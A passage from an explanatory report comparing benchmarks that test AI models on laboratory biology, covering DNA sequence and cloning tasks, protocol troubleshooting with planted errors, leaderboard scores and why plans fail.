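| GPT-5.2 | 34.5% | 60.9% | 26.4 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 38.2% | 58.3% | 20.1 |
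| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 56.4% | 16.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.9% | 51.9% | 17.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.5% | 47.1% | 14.6 |

Tools change the ranking as well as the scores. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first of the five models without tools and third with them, so a laboratory that chose a model by its unaided score could choose the wrong one. The runs with tools also used a high reasoning effort, which gives a model more time to work on each answer, so the gains are not due to tools alone. Those runs covered 14 of the 15 parts, while most of the runs without tools covered all 15.

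Web search helped most clearly where the answer was in ordinary text, greatly improving scores on papers, patents and trials. It also improved scores on supplementary files, but these remained far below scores on the main text. Database tasks were among the hardest with or without tools.

### Newer scores from the developers

Since the leaderboard was last updated, AI companies have published their own LABBench2 scores. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) reports that GPT-Rosalind, a model specialised for biology and drug discovery, beat the general-purpose GPT-5.4 on six of 11 LABBench2 tasks, with the biggest improvement in designing cloning experiments. This is modest evidence that specialisation helps, since GPT-Rosalind had no advantage on the other five tasks. Skill at searching and reading documents may depend little on extra training in biology.

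Google's scores are much higher than anything on the leaderboard. Tabbit's *Google's official benchmarks and reproduction boundaries* (2026), an analysis by a company that makes a web browser, transcribes the table that Google published with Gemini 3.8 Flash in September 2026. It gives these LABBench2 scores:

- Gemini 3.8 Flash: 86.2%
- Claude Opus 5: 84.2%
- Gemini 3.7 Flash: 82.1%
- GPT-5.6 Sol: 82.1%
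- GPT-5.6 Terra: 81.2%
- Claude Sonnet 5: 80.1%

A model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, gives the same 82.1% for that model.

The best average on Edison's leaderboard is 60.9%. A system that matched the highest score on each of the 15 parts would still average only 67%. Models have certainly improved since March, but the 25-point gap between GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.8 Flash is not a reliable measure of that improvement, because the conditions may have been very different.

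Google's launch table doesn't list the tools the models had for LABBench2. On Edison's leaderboard, tools and extra effort together raised scores by 15 to 26 points. A harness with a terminal and open internet access could raise scores further, because an agent could download a supplementary spreadsheet and search it with code.

The table also gives a single number but doesn't show how Google averaged the parts. Edison gives each of the 15 parts equal weight, so figures and tables, with three modes each, make up 40% of the total. If figures and tables each counted only once, leaving 11 tasks, the imaginary system would average 68% with both in image mode and 63% with both in retrieval mode. That five-point gap is larger than the two points that separate Gemini 3.8 Flash from Claude Opus 5.

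Another possible difference is that some of the LABBench2 questions were in Gemini 3.8 Flash's training data. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) states that the model's knowledge runs to March 2026 in some areas, and the questions went online in February.

Comparisons within Google's table are safer if all six models ran under the same conditions, which is not clear from the table. The scores are also close together. With 1,912 tasks, the sampling error on a score of 86% is about 1.6 points either way, so the order of neighbouring models could easily be due to chance.

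The high totals suggest that databases and supplementary files have become less of an obstacle. If Gemini 3.8 Flash still scored only 45% and 37% on those two tasks, it would need about 92% or more on the other tasks to reach 86.2%, whether Google averaged over tasks or over individual questions. Those other tasks include figures in retrieval mode and work with DNA sequences, where the best scores in March were below 45%. The model has more likely improved on databases and supplementary files too, but only separate scores for each task could confirm this.

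## Working with DNA sequences and planning cloning experiments

A DNA sequence has to be exact. One wrong letter in a primer can stop a reaction, and the scientist may not notice for days or weeks. In 2024, LAB-Bench tested models on DNA sequences and cloning with multiple-choice questions. Its successors require models to produce a design, such as a pair of primers or a complete cloning plan, and then run that design through a simulation.

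### Primers and three ways to join DNA

DNA has two strands that run in opposite directions. A on one strand pairs with T on the other, and C with G, so biologists usually write out only one strand. PCR, which copies a chosen stretch of DNA, needs a primer for each strand. The forward primer has the same letters as the start of the stretch. The reverse primer is the reverse complement of the end of the stretch, which the designer gets by replacing each letter with its partner and reversing the order. Most primers are about 20 letters long, but they can carry extra letters at one end, which become part of every copy.

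Most cloning experiments aim to produce a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy as they multiply. In restriction cloning, restriction enzymes cut the plasmid and the new piece of DNA wherever a specific short sequence occurs. The cut ends often have a few unpaired letters. Ends with matching letters stick together, and another enzyme, ligase, seals the joint. Both pieces need compatible cutting sites, as Opentrons' *High School DNA Assembly Worksheet* explains.

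In Gibson assembly, the designer gives neighbouring pieces of DNA the same 20 to 40 letters at the ends that should meet, so the method doesn't depend on cutting sites. An enzyme removes part of one strand at each end, the exposed letters pair up, and two other enzymes fill the gaps and seal the strands. The kit protocol in OpenWetWare's *Year 3 BME Group Project 22-23* joins two or three pieces in 15 minutes at 50 °C.

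Golden Gate assembly uses restriction enzymes that cut just outside the sequence they recognise, so the designer can choose the unpaired letters at each joint. If every joint has different letters, many pieces can join in one tube and in only one order. But the enzyme will also cut any piece that has its recognition sequence in the middle, so the designer has to change that sequence first.

### Picking an answer in SeqQA and the CloningScenarios

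SeqQA, the sequence part of LAB-Bench, consists of formulaic multiple-choice questions. For example, a model might be given a gene and have to choose which of four primer pairs would copy it. The models tested in 2024 answered without tools, so their low scores are weak evidence of how well they could have done with ordinary DNA software.

The 41 CloningScenarios are much longer. Each describes a situation from a real cloning project and asks a question that takes several steps to answer. Rodriques expected a trained molecular biologist to need at least ten minutes for one. He thought high accuracy on them would probably be sufficient, and might even be necessary, for an AI system to be valuable to molecular biologists.

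Declining hard questions let some models beat chance on precision here. Suppose, for example, that a model faces 40 questions, each with four possible answers and the option to decline. All four answers look plausible on 20 hard questions, so a guess has a 25% chance of being right. The model can rule out two answers on the 20 easier ones, which raises the chance to 50%. If it guesses on everything, it will get about 15 right, and its precision and accuracy will both be 37.5%. If it declines the hard questions, it will get about 10 of the other 20 right, so its precision will rise to 50% and its accuracy will fall to 25%, even though its knowledge of cloning is the same.

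Rodriques warned that the human baseline may be too low because evaluators often skipped the CloningScenarios questions, and a skipped question lowers accuracy as much as a wrong answer does. He also suspected that human baselines would stop being meaningful as tasks got harder. Models have since passed the human score on CloningScenarios, but Laurent and colleagues repeat his warning about skipped questions when they report this result.

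### A simulated PCR, step by step

Each of the 20 types of task in SeqQA2, the open-response successor to SeqQA, has its own verifier.

An invented example with a 40-letter sequence shows how a verifier can check primers. Real sequences and primers are longer, and real verifiers may apply more rules.

GATTACAGGC TCTAGACCTG AAGTCCATGC CATTCGGATA

The task is to copy at least letters 11 to 30, the two middle blocks. The model proposes TTACAGGC as the forward primer and TCCGAATG as the reverse primer. The program then works through four steps:

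1. It searches both strands for the forward primer and finds one match, at letters 3 to 10 of the written strand. Copying from there runs to the right.
2. It works out the reverse complement of the reverse primer, CATTCGGA, and finds one match, at letters 31 to 38. Copying from there runs to the left.
3. Since the primers point towards each other, it takes everything from letter 3 to letter 38 as the product, which is 36 letters long.
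4. It checks that the product contains letters 11 to 30 unchanged. It does, so the pair passes.

An easy mistake is to copy the end of the stretch as written and propose CATTCGGA as the reverse primer. A person checking by eye might accept it because those letters appear in the right place. In the simulation, both primers would point to the right, so no product would form and the answer would fail.

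A stricter verifier would also check whether both primers work at the same temperature. For very short primers, a rule of thumb estimates the temperature in °C at which half of them come loose from the DNA:

T = 2 × (number of A and T) + 4 × (number of G and C)

Each primer in the example has four letters that are A or T and four that are G or C, so both have a calculated melting temperature of 24 °C. The temperatures match, but real PCR runs at much higher temperatures, which is one reason real primers are longer.

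Biologists already use simulation software to plan cloning experiments. *Pydna*, an open-source Python package, simulates PCR and cut-and-paste cloning. Benchmark makers can therefore build on established methods, and a laboratory could use similar methods to check a model's suggestions before ordering DNA.

### How the sequence reaches the model, and which skills fail

On SeqQA2, models did slightly better when the sequence was in the prompt than when the same sequence was in a file. GPT-5.2 Pro's file scores are misleadingly low because its interface did not accept the right file types.

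Models scored very poorly when they had to look up the sequence themselves. GPT-5.2 got 9.5% in this mode without tools, and 11.5% when Generality Labs repeated the test. These low scores are unsurprising because a model without tools can only recall the sequence from its training. But Laurent and colleagues found that models with tools also did very badly, which is consistent with the models' weak results on database questions.

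For complete cloning plans, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, both with tools, scored higher when they received the sequences as files rather than in the prompt. Laurent and colleagues suspect length is the reason, since many of these sequences have 3,000 letters or more. A program can read a long file directly, while a model that gets the sequence in its prompt may have to copy thousands of letters into its code without a mistake.

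Tools raised scores on both sequence tasks substantially and narrowed the differences between models. The best average on SeqQA2 is still only 44.2%, by Claude Opus 4.6 on Laurent and colleagues' leaderboard, and the average combines very different skills:

- Models did worst when they had to find or change a specific stretch within a longer sequence, for example to design primers or identify an amino acid, one of the building blocks of the protein that a gene encodes.
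- They did better on properties of a whole sequence, such as its complexity or how well it lines up with another.
- Some tasks that depend on calculation, such as finding the share of G and C or the speed of an enzyme reaction, improved especially with tools.

Language models usually process text in chunks of several letters, which may make it hard for them to count positions in a DNA sequence or reverse it. A few lines of code can do both exactly. Laurent and colleagues recommend giving models specialized sequence software like the kind human experts have long had.

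### Complete plans in CloningQA

CloningQA tests whether a model can plan a whole cloning project, whereas each CloningScenarios question covers one narrow aspect of a project. In each of CloningQA's 14 scenarios, the model has to choose or design the DNA and enzymes and list every step, using restriction cloning, Gibson assembly or Golden Gate assembly. The model writes the plan in a simple formal language, so a program can check each component and then simulate the whole procedure.

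Claude Opus 4.6 again has the highest average score, 35.7%. An earlier version of the leaderboard put Gemini 3 Pro first with 42.9%. Both versions list 32 runs, so the method of counting probably changed rather than the results. The two figures differ by only one of the 14 scenarios, which is far less than the sampling error. GPT-5.2 scored 28.6% both in the original test and in the rerun by Generality Labs, where it declined about 40% of the scenarios on biosecurity grounds.

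### BenchBench-Cloning

Benchling's BenchBench-Cloning, from October 2026, is a larger test of the same kind. In each of its 50 protocol-development tasks, the agent gets a scientist's description of the plasmid to build and an inventory of up to eight starting plasmids, with notes on their properties. The finished plasmids are 2,800 to 15,200 letters long. The agent has two hours, no internet access and a set of analysis tools, including Primer3, a standard program for designing primers. It can build its protocol from 42 laboratory operations.

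Many of the tasks depend on a property of the materials that a sequence alone doesn't reveal. In 11 of the 50, the main difficulty is methylation. Many laboratory bacteria attach small chemical tags, called methyl groups, to certain short sequences in their DNA, and some restriction enzymes can't cut where the tags are. A plan that looks correct can fail because the plasmid stays uncut. The agent has to consider which bacteria the plasmid came from, then either avoid the blocked site or obtain the plasmid without the tags before cutting it.

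The other 15 tasks test construct design. The agent receives only a scientific objective and has to decide which constructs, or pieces of DNA assembled for a purpose, would meet it. The table gives the results that Sivakumar and colleagues report for each system at its highest effort setting.

| System | Protocol attempts that passed | Protocol tasks solved at least once in ten attempts | Construct-design attempts that passed | All 65 tasks | Cost per protocol attempt |
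|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.0% | 36 of 50 | 42.7% | 30.6% | $2.08 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 16.4% | 33 of 50 | 41.3% | 22.2% | $0.46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 19.0% | 29 of 50 | 25.3% | 20.5% | $4.69 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 15.2% | 21 of 50 | 30.7% | 18.8% | $2.73 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 15.6% | 30 of 50 | 17.3% | 16.0% | $7.23 |
| Grok 4.7 | 6.2% | 17 of 50 | 26.7% | 10.9% | $5.30 |
| Kimi K3 | 5.4% | 16 of 50 | 20.0% | 8.8% | $1.49 |
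| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4.0% | 8 of 50 | 24.0% | 8.6% | $1.29 |

Gemini 3.8 Flash comes last, although it had the highest score in Google's own LABBench2 table, 86.2%. Cloning is a very small part of LABBench2, so a high total score is weak evidence that a model can plan a cloning experiment.

GPT-6 Astra passed 27% of its attempts at the 50 protocol tasks and solved 72% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts. If the tasks were all equally hard for it, it would have solved about 96% of them at least once (1 − 0.73¹⁰), so some tasks are much harder for it than others. It solved only two tasks in all ten attempts.

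Ten attempts by GPT-6.1 Sol cost slightly less than one by Claude Opus 5.5, and for 33 of the 50 tasks, at least one of the ten produces a working protocol. The saving is useful only if a laboratory can identify the working protocol. It could run all ten in a good simulator and discard those that fail. Without such a simulator, it would need an expert to read them.

### Why the plans fail

Together, the eight systems failed 3,450 protocol attempts. In 2,431 (70%), the first error that stopped the simulator was in the primers. Another 594 ended without a single pure product, and only 24 ended with the wrong sequence. The agents usually knew what to build, but they chose materials and steps that would not work together.

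Many of the rejected primers would have been suitable individually but not as a pair, because the two would stick to each other or needed annealing temperatures too far apart. Primer3 can detect these faults, so many agents apparently failed to check their pairs or ignored the result. In other attempts, the cut plasmid had ends that fit each other, and the agent did nothing to stop it from closing again without the new DNA.

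These counts are limited because the simulator stops at the first error, so it may miss later faults in a protocol with bad primers. Systems that rely more on PCR also have more chances to make primer errors. Sivakumar and colleagues did not test the protocols in a laboratory, where a primer pair that breaks the simulator's rules might still work, so some scores could be too low. Others could be too high, because the simulator omits many things that go wrong in a real experiment.

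In construct design, agents usually made the requested change but missed another that the experiment needed. In one task, a scientist is studying how cells continue reading a gene after a stop signal. Cells read genetic messages three letters at a time, so there are three possible reading frames, depending on where they start. The scientist wants the smallest set of constructs that will show which frame the cell uses after the signal. In 38 of the 39 submitted sets, the agent correctly built a reference construct and one for each frame. But a cell can also stop at the signal and start reading again further along, and only a fifth construct, a control, can distinguish that from reading straight through. None of the sets included this control, though several systems mentioned the possibility of restarting in their written answers.

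Some systems made the opposite error and designed too many constructs. Another task requires the smallest set of constructs that can resolve a discrepancy between measurements, and four are enough. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol designed eight every time and failed all their attempts, while the other six systems passed most of theirs. Extra constructs take laboratory time and money, but the larger set would still have resolved the discrepancy, so this failure is less serious than a missing control.

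Some failures had little to do with biology. On the ten tasks that also use a model judge, 142 attempts passed the program's checks, but the judge scored 34 of them too low to pass, most often because the plan lacked a clear route from materials a scientist could order to the final product. The program could also be too strict. When Sivakumar and colleagues reviewed some of the designs it had rejected, they accepted 27, mostly after reformatting the agent's record without changing any values. Of these, 22 became full passes, about one in eight of the 171 passes across all systems.

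Rodriques predicted that high accuracy on the CloningScenarios would probably be enough to make an AI system valuable. Models have passed the human score there, but most of the complete plans that newer models write still fail. His prediction could still be right, because a score above a weak human baseline may not be high, and a flawed plan can still save an expert time. But the failures suggest that a plan's value depends on who uses it. Sivakumar and colleagues found that failed plans typically read as complete and well reasoned, so the people most likely to rely on them are also the least able to spot the mistakes.

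### SecureBio's ABC-Bench

For SecureBio's ABC-Bench (June 2026), Liu and colleagues ran eight models ten times on each of three tasks. Biologists spent 175 hours on the same tasks as a human baseline.

In the fragment-design task, the agent divides a DNA sequence into pieces that a company can manufacture and that Gibson assembly can join. A program checks the pieces' sizes and overlaps, and whether they join to form the original sequence.

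The robot task is to write a Python script that makes a liquid-handling robot, a machine that moves small volumes between tubes, carry out Gibson assembly. A simulation checks the volumes, equipment, transfers and incubation. The script has to account for the length of the DNA as well as its concentration. In the version for human experts, for example, the plasmid solution is four times as concentrated by weight as the solutions of the new pieces, but each plasmid is about 2.7 times as long as a piece, so the same volume contains only about 1.5 times as many molecules.

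The remaining task concerns the screening that companies apply to orders for DNA.

| | Fragment design | Liquid-handling robot |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.96 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Human experts (mean) | 0.33 | 0.20 |

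The scores leave out refusals, which made up half or more of the fragment-design samples for Claude Opus 4, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. All the robot results come from simulation, except for three physical experiments.

These models do well on ABC-Bench, while newer ones fail most of the tasks in BenchBench-Cloning. One reason is that ABC-Bench specifies the method, and good instructions for both Gibson assembly and the robot are public, whereas in BenchBench-Cloning the agent has to choose a method that suits the materials. Another is that ABC-Bench gives partial credit, while a BenchBench-Cloning protocol either passes or fails. If a protocol requires ten independent decisions and an agent gets each one right 88% of the time, it would score 0.88 on average with partial credit for each decision, but it would get all ten right only 0.88¹⁰, or about 28%, of the time.

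### Why the experts scored so low

The 12 experts averaged 0.33 on fragment design, but their scores were sharply divided. Liu and colleagues also report where each model would rank among the experts. Together with the average, those rankings imply that about seven experts scored zero or close to it, four scored about 0.75 and one got full marks. The experts who produced a working answer did about as well as several of the models.

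Coding mistakes explain part of this split. Experts had to write a Python function to divide any sequence into fragments, so one logic error could spoil an otherwise sound design. The testers corrected simple slips such as wrong indentation, but not faulty logic. Some errors were biological, for example when an expert ruled out suitable overlaps too early.

The models had one advantage over the experts, since they could test their code and submit the finished fragments. But the experts' instructions came from an earlier version of the prompt that gave more guidance, including the length and GC content of the overlaps. Liu and colleagues later removed these hints because newer models did better without them. The team also changed the robot task slightly after the experts had finished, and gave the models a copy of the kit manual that people could find online.

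Biologists usually design fragments by hand or with a dedicated browser-based tool such as NEBuilder, rather than by writing a program. Liu and colleagues suggest that a more informative baseline would let people use their usual tools. They also think feedback after the first task would have raised scores on the later ones, because some experts might then have spent less time on background research and more on checking their answers.

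## Finding faults in laboratory protocols

A simulator can reject a faulty cloning plan before anyone orders DNA, but many laboratory failures appear only when the work is finished. For example, a scientist might follow a protocol, the written steps of an experiment, and end up with an empty plate. Finding out why is called troubleshooting.

Most benchmarks for this skill start with a working protocol. The makers change a step so that the experiment would fail, describe the failure and ask the model for the cause or the remedy. Because they planted the error, they know the answer without running the experiment.

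### One planted error in two formats

Take an invented example from a routine cloning step, getting a plasmid into bacteria. The working protocol has four steps:

1. Thaw the bacteria on ice, add the plasmid and wait 30 minutes.
2. Heat the tube to 42 °C for 45 seconds, which helps the bacteria take up DNA.
3. Cool the tube on ice, add growth medium and keep it at 37 °C for an hour.
4. Spread the bacteria on a plate with an antibiotic that kills any without the plasmid.

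The question writer changes 42 °C to 72 °C, which is hot enough to kill the bacteria. The model receives the altered protocol and a report that no colonies grew, either on the antibiotic plate or on a second plate without antibiotic. If only the antibiotic plate were empty, the cause could be too little plasmid or too much antibiotic, but bacteria that don't grow even without antibiotic were probably already dead.

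In multiple-choice form, the question is which change would fix the problem:

- A. Use five times as much plasmid.
- B. Heat the tube to 42 °C instead of 72 °C.
- C. Halve the amount of antibiotic.
- D. Extend the hour at 37 °C to two hours.

A model can rule out A and C using the second plate, and option B points to the faulty number. In open-response form, the model has to find the error by searching every step. It might answer that someone had let the bacteria thaw and refreeze before the experiment, which could also leave both plates empty. A good scientist might check that, but it isn't the planted error, so the answer would get no credit.

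### ProtocolQA and OpenAI's open-response version

ProtocolQA, the protocol part of LAB-Bench, is multiple-choice. As Rodriques pointed out, its questions don't require tools, so the lack of web search cannot explain why most models did much worse than people on it in 2024. In *BioProBench*, Liu, Lv and colleagues (2025) later tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on 108 protocol questions from LAB-Bench, and it got about 60% right.

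OpenAI turned 108 of the ProtocolQA questions into short-answer questions to make them harder and more realistic. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the questions present common published protocols with "egregious errors," and the model has to explain how to fix the procedure. OpenAI gave the questions to 19 scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience. The median expert scored 42%, and a consensus baseline, which presumably pools the experts' answers, scored 54%.

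In February 2026, every model in the card scored below both figures. Refusals made up less than 4% of answers, so they could explain only a small part of the gap. A score of 43.8% is sometimes cited for GPT-5.3-Codex, but this contradicts the card's text because it would put the model just above the median expert. OpenAI's April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 again puts all models below 54% but no longer mentions the median, so some models may have passed it by then. With 108 questions, the sampling error is about nine points either way, so a model that scores a few points below the median expert may be just as good.

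Because the protocols are public, a model with web access could find the original and compare it with the test version. OpenAI therefore turned off browsing when it tested its Codex models. It also built TroubleshootingBench, which has 52 protocols that are not available online and three questions on each. Scientists wrote down procedures they had used, significantly altering several steps if a procedure came from a publication. They then introduced subtle or realistic mistakes, such as breaking up a sample in the wrong way, and described what went wrong as a result.

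Twelve experts took this test, and a score of 36.4% was at the 80th percentile. On the open-response ProtocolQA, the median expert score was 42%. The two groups were different people, but the gap suggests that unfamiliar protocols with subtle errors are harder even for professionals.

### Longer protocols in ProtocolQA2

ProtocolQA2, the version in LABBench2, has 125 open-response questions about longer and more complex protocols. The protocols come from the public website protocols.io, STAR Methods (the methods sections of Cell Press journals) and the question writers' own laboratories. Some of the writers' protocols are unpublished, so a model can't find the originals online. For some questions, the model has to find the error in the protocol's published form, such as a PDF.

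Laurent and colleagues told the writers to choose an error that would cause an unambiguous negative result, then describe that result and ask what error could explain it. The prompt also includes an instruction to name only one important error, because models tend to suggest several changes.

This instruction matters because a model is more likely to include the right cause if it can list several. Suppose a model gives a 50% chance to the wrong temperature, 30% to refrozen bacteria and 10% to a bad batch of growth medium, and these estimates are accurate on average. It will be right half the time if it has to name one cause, but its answer will include the right one 90% of the time if it can list all three, even though its estimates are the same.

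### Harmless changes in BioLP-bench

A model could do well on ProtocolQA by looking for anything unusual in the text. BioLP-bench (Ivanov, 2024) makes this harder by adding changes that would not affect the outcome, which the model must ignore while finding the mistake that would ruin the experiment. In the cloning example, waiting 35 minutes on ice instead of 30 would be a harmless change. A model might flag it if it only compares the protocol with the usual numbers and doesn't take into account what each step is for.

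The benchmark covers 11 techniques, including PCR and DNA sequencing, and a model judge grades the open answers. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives these scores for four open models:

- gpt-oss-120b: 25.0%
- CWM, the model that the report assesses: 17.7%
- Llama 4 Maverick: 15.9%
- Qwen3-Coder: 12.5%

The margins of error, between 2.3 and 3.1 points, imply about 770 graded answers per model, so gpt-oss-120b's lead is unlikely to be due to chance. The scores are a poor guide to what the leading models of 2026 can do, because the models tested are weaker.

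### True or false in BioProBench

Experts have to write the errors for ProtocolQA2 by hand, which limits its size. For BioProBench, Liu and colleagues at Peking University collected 26,933 protocols from six sources, the largest being protocols.io and the video journal JoVE. They had a language model insert errors by changing a reagent, a value such as a time or temperature, or an operation. BioProBench has more than 550,000 items, mostly for training, and its test uses about 1,000 for each type of task.

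In the error task, the model sees one step with some context, such as the steps before and after it, and answers whether the step is correct. The ten models tested scored between 56% and 65%. The published figures imply that about half of the steps contained an error, so guessing would score about 50%.

OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 have similar accuracy, at 62.3% and 62.9%, but they behave very differently. The table shows how each would classify 100 flawed steps and 100 sound ones, based on its published precision and recall (the share of flawed steps a model finds).

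| Model | Flawed steps found | Flawed steps missed | Sound steps wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 30 | 70 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66 | 34 | 41 |

DeepSeek-R1 would probably be more useful for checking a protocol before an expensive experiment, since rechecking a correct step takes a few minutes and missing a real error can waste weeks. But when a long protocol is almost entirely correct, the model's false alarms could make the one important warning easy to miss.

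A true-or-false answer also doesn't show whether the model found the actual error. In a variant of the task, Liu and colleagues also asked for the reasoning, and a model judge compared the stated reason with the planted error. Accuracy was 60% to 69%, but the consistency score for the reasons was only 15% to 45%, so the models often gave the right answer for a wrong reason. Biologists agreed with the judge in 94% of 200 sampled cases, so grading mistakes are unlikely to explain the gap.

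Gemini 2.5 Pro found 51% of the flawed steps by itself, while a system that could search the BioProBench library of protocols found 84%. Since the test items come from the same library, the system may sometimes have been able to retrieve the original protocol and compare it with the test item. On the 108 LAB-Bench questions, searching this library raised the score from about 60% to 64%, a gain of about four questions, which is well within the sampling error.

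BioProBench tests other skills that a person needs to follow a protocol. When models had to put shuffled steps back in order, the best model got the whole sequence right 52% of the time. It put about 90% of all pairs of steps in the right order (its average rank correlation, Kendall's tau, was 0.81), but one misplaced step can ruin an experiment. Models also did worse on questions about exact quantities than on questions about what to do, which matters because many planted errors are wrong numbers.

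The table compares the planted-error tests. The number for BioLP-bench is the estimate above and may include repeated attempts at the same item.

| Benchmark | Source of protocols | Kind of error | Items | Answer format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | Common published protocols | Planted error with a described failure | 108 in OpenAI's selection | Multiple choice |
| OpenAI's version of ProtocolQA | The same | The same | 108 | Short answer |
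| TroubleshootingBench | Experts' own procedures, not online | Subtle or realistic mistakes in carrying out a step | 156 | Short answer |
| ProtocolQA2 | protocols.io, STAR Methods and experts' own | Expert-planted error with an unambiguous failure | 125 | Open response, one error only |
| BioLP-bench | Protocols for 11 techniques | Fatal mistake alongside harmless changes | About 770 graded answers | Open response, model judge |
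| BioProBench, error task | Six protocol collections | Reagent, value or operation changed by a language model | About 1,000 | True or false |

### Correct answers that are missing from the key

An answer key lists the error that the writer planted, but the protocol may have other problems. Published protocols often leave out details, so a model might identify a real flaw in the original text and be marked wrong because the key doesn't include it.

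Asking for a single error does not solve this problem and can make it worse. It stops a model from gaining marks with a long list, but a model that identifies two real errors can lose the mark by naming the one the question writer did not have in mind. A scientist with a failed experiment would usually prefer two or three likely causes in order of probability. Grading such a list, with less credit when the correct cause is ranked lower, would better match what the scientist needs and still discourage padding.

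Requiring an unambiguous failure is a better safeguard, because a precise description of the result can rule out most other causes if the question writer thinks of them. In the invented example, the second plate rules out a problem with the antibiotic but not refrozen bacteria.

The experts' median of 42% on OpenAI's version suggests that the problem could be significant, because that is surprisingly low for egregious errors in common protocols. Some experts may have been working outside their field, or they may have named plausible causes that were missing from the key. The published averages can't distinguish between these explanations, but other specialists could, by reviewing the rejected answers without knowing whether a person or a model wrote them.

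Another risk of using a language model to plant errors is that the altered step may still work. One multiple-choice item in BioProBench asks whether to wait 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 minutes for worms to settle on a coated glass slide. The correct answer is 30 because that is the time in the source protocol, but 40 minutes might work just as well. Liu and colleagues had experts check every item in the test set, including whether the wrong options were meaningful. But nobody ran the experiments, so the reviewers could only judge from experience whether a different time would spoil the result.

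*BioPRM* (2026), a newer data set for checking protocols step by step, defines errors more strictly. A step is not wrong merely because it differs from the reference protocol or omits an optional detail. For the protocols the team collected itself, two reviewers with biological expertise also judged each item without seeing the intended answer. This check is useful because an item is probably faulty if neither reviewer finds the planted error or both find a different one.

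### How a planted error differs from a real failure

Even with a perfect answer key, a planted error is simpler than most real failures. Planting an error guarantees that the text contains a mistake and that this mistake explains the result. In a laboratory, the protocol may be correct, and the cause may be an old enzyme, a faulty incubator, a tube left on the bench or several small problems combined. Scientists often can't identify the cause from the text and have to run another test to narrow it down.

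Some benchmarks address parts of this objection. BioProBench includes sound steps, so a model can't assume that something is wrong. TroubleshootingBench covers mistakes in carrying out a step as well as mistakes in the written protocol. The Virology Capabilities Test includes images of results in its questions about virus experiments. Laurent and colleagues acknowledge that LABBench2 still simplifies bench work and leaves out ambiguous goals and work that takes weeks.

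Planted errors simplify real troubleshooting, but they are worth keeping because they provide a reliable answer to grade against. When a real experiment fails, the scientist may fix it by changing three things at once and never learn which one mattered. Planted errors are best suited to testing whether a model understands what each step does, which is necessary for troubleshooting but only part of it.

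### Real changes in BenchBench-Protocol

*BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) takes its tasks from changes that scientists made to published protocols on Benchling's platform during real work. The team compared the adapted protocols with the originals to see what had to change for a new experiment, including any later steps that the change affected. They turned these differences into questions and weighted rubrics. At least two scientists with doctorates and three years' experience reviewed each task, and the team kept only highly rated tasks.

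The result is 149 tasks from 96 published protocols in nine areas of laboratory biology. Protein work, cell culture, cloning and staining make up nearly three quarters of them, while animal work and chemical synthesis have only three tasks between them. Each task also has a main purpose:

- checking a plan for gaps or mistakes (38 tasks)
- interpreting a measurement or result (35)
- troubleshooting (29)
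- deciding what to record (23)
- adapting a procedure (14)
- calculating quantities (6)
- proposing a follow-up experiment (4)

Less than a fifth of the benchmark is therefore strictly troubleshooting, so its total score is not directly comparable to a ProtocolQA score. Checking a plan is closely related, though, since it means finding a fault before it causes a failure. Answers to the troubleshooting tasks can also get credit for proposing a test that would distinguish between likely causes, whereas answers to a planted-error question get credit only for the cause or its remedy.

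A model judge gives each rubric criterion 0, 1 or 2 points, and each criterion has a weight. If criterion i has weight wᵢ and receives sᵢ points, the score is

Σ wᵢsᵢ / (2 Σ wᵢ)

For example, if an answer gets full credit on a criterion with weight 5, half credit on one with weight 3 and no credit on one with weight 2, its score is (10 + 3 + 0) / 20, or 65%. The table gives the average results from August 2026, with each model at its highest reasoning setting and given internet access.

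| Model | Average of ten attempts | Best of ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.2% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47.1% | 57.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 45.7% | 62.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 45.3% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 41.3% | 52.7% |
| Inkling | 39.4% | 54.1% |
| Grok 4.5 | 38.9% | 53.3% |
| GLM 5.2 | 36.9% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 34.1% | 47.6% |

Claude Opus 5 has a clear lead, with a 95% interval from 56.8% to 61.5%. Formatting errors partly explain some of the lower scores. GLM 5.2 gave badly formatted answers in 12.1% of its attempts, and these counted as zero. Its valid answers averaged about 42%, close to GPT-5.6 Luna.

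Kimi K3 scores slightly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on average but higher when only the best of ten attempts counts, because its answers vary more. This advantage is harder to use here than with cloning plans, because no simulator can check general advice on a protocol to identify the best attempt.

Sivakumar and colleagues found that models did relatively well at drawing conclusions from experimental evidence. They did worse on tasks that required tacit knowledge (practical know-how learned at the bench) or a sense of which explanation an expert would consider most likely. The researchers suspect this explains the weaker results on troubleshooting and adaptation.

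### Whether the scientist's change is the right answer

Using real changes makes the tasks more realistic, but the answer key can still omit valid answers. A scientist may have chosen a reagent because it was already in the freezer, and a model that recommends an equally good alternative could lose points. Expert review reduces this risk, and a rubric can give partial credit for the right reasoning. Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026), whose *K-Bench* test is built from requests that scientists sent to a commercial AI agent, describe both benchmarks as giving up a clean answer key to stay closer to real scientific work.

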